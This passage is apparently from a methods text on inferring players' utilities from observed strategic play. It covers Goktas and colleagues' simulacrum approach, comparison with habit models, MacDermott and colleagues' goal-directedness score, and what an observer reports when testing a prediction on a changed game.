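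If the observer has only samples of play, the method searches for strategies as well as payoffs. It penalises differences between simulated and observed play, and any gain a player could make by deviating from the simulated strategies. Goktas and colleagues call the resulting payoffs and strategies a simulacrum. The payoffs need not be the true ones, which the observer cannot identify if other payoffs would produce the same equilibrium. But the simulacrum gives a definite prediction, whereas payoffs alone may allow several equilibria.

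They tested the approach on simulated markets, where they knew what buyers were willing to pay, and on prices in Spanish electricity markets. It predicted the electricity prices better than ARIMA, a standard method that forecasts a series from its past values and uses no utilities. This is good evidence that an equilibrium model can be useful for forecasting. But predicting prices after a rule change is harder than forecasting them in an existing market, because the change might move the firms to an equilibrium other than the one in the simulacrum.

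### Comparing with models that use no utility

An inferred utility function should at least predict better than a model of simple habit. Suppose a habit model gives the player with the grim partner a 0.95 probability of cooperating in every round. The hypothesis that α = 0.6 and δ = 0.9 gives the same probability to whichever action has the higher expected utility. Both models predict cooperation equally well in the original game, but the utility hypothesis predicts defection when the chance of another round falls to 0.6. If the player then defects, the log probability of that action is −0.05 under the utility hypothesis and −3.0 under the habit model, compared with −0.69 for guessing at random.

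In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) use a similar comparison to measure how far a system appears to pursue a goal. In their example, a mouse sees cheese on its left or right and moves towards it 80% of the time. They assume that the mouse values the cheese and choose the precision in the quantal response formula that best predicts its moves. The average log probability of those moves is then −0.50, compared with −0.69 for random guessing, and the mouse's score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always went to the cheese would score 0.69, the highest possible score for a choice between two actions. Multiplying the utility by 10 doesn't change the score, because the best precision becomes ten times smaller.

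A high score doesn't show which goal the system has. A player who always cooperates with a grim partner gets the maximum score under the hypothesis that the player likes cooperating, and also under the hypothesis that α = 1.6 and δ = 0.5. MacDermott and colleagues point out that if utility may depend on a system's own actions, any system that makes definite choices can get the maximum. The score also covers only observed situations. They suggest that interventions might distinguish true goals from ones that happen to fit.

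The observer should fix the precision before testing an inferred utility on a changed game. The measure allows negative precision, so a system that always does the worst thing for a goal scores as highly as one that always does the best. If a hypothesis predicts cooperation in the new game and the player always defects, an observer who refits the precision to the new choices could give the failed hypothesis a perfect score.

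### What to report

A reader needs enough information to repeat the prediction and see which assumptions it depends on. The table shows what to report for a player who cooperated with a partner playing grim trigger when the chance of another round was 0.9 and defected when it was 0.6.

| What to state | In the example |
|---|---|
| Identified set | α is between 0.2 and 0.8 |
| Assumed discount factor | δ equals the chance of another round, so the player has no other reason to discount the future |
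| Assumed behaviour | The player knows the partner's strategy and responds to it optimally |
| Normalisation | Mutual defection is worth 0 and lone defection 2 |
| Changed game used as a test | The chance of another round is 0.9, and the partner punishes a defection for one round before cooperating again |
| Prediction | Defection |
| Prediction of a rival model | Cooperation, if the player is following a habit formed in the original game |

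The observer has already used the drop to 0.6 to narrow the range of α, so the test uses the player's behaviour with the forgiving partner instead. The player would cooperate with that partner only if 1.9α were at least 2, and no α in the identified set is that high, so the prediction is that the player won't cooperate. If δ is uncertain, the observer should report the possible pairs of α and δ and whether all the pairs lead to the same prediction. The observer should also report the test result. If the player does cooperate, at least one of the stated assumptions is wrong, and the range from 0.2 to 0.8 can no longer be trusted.
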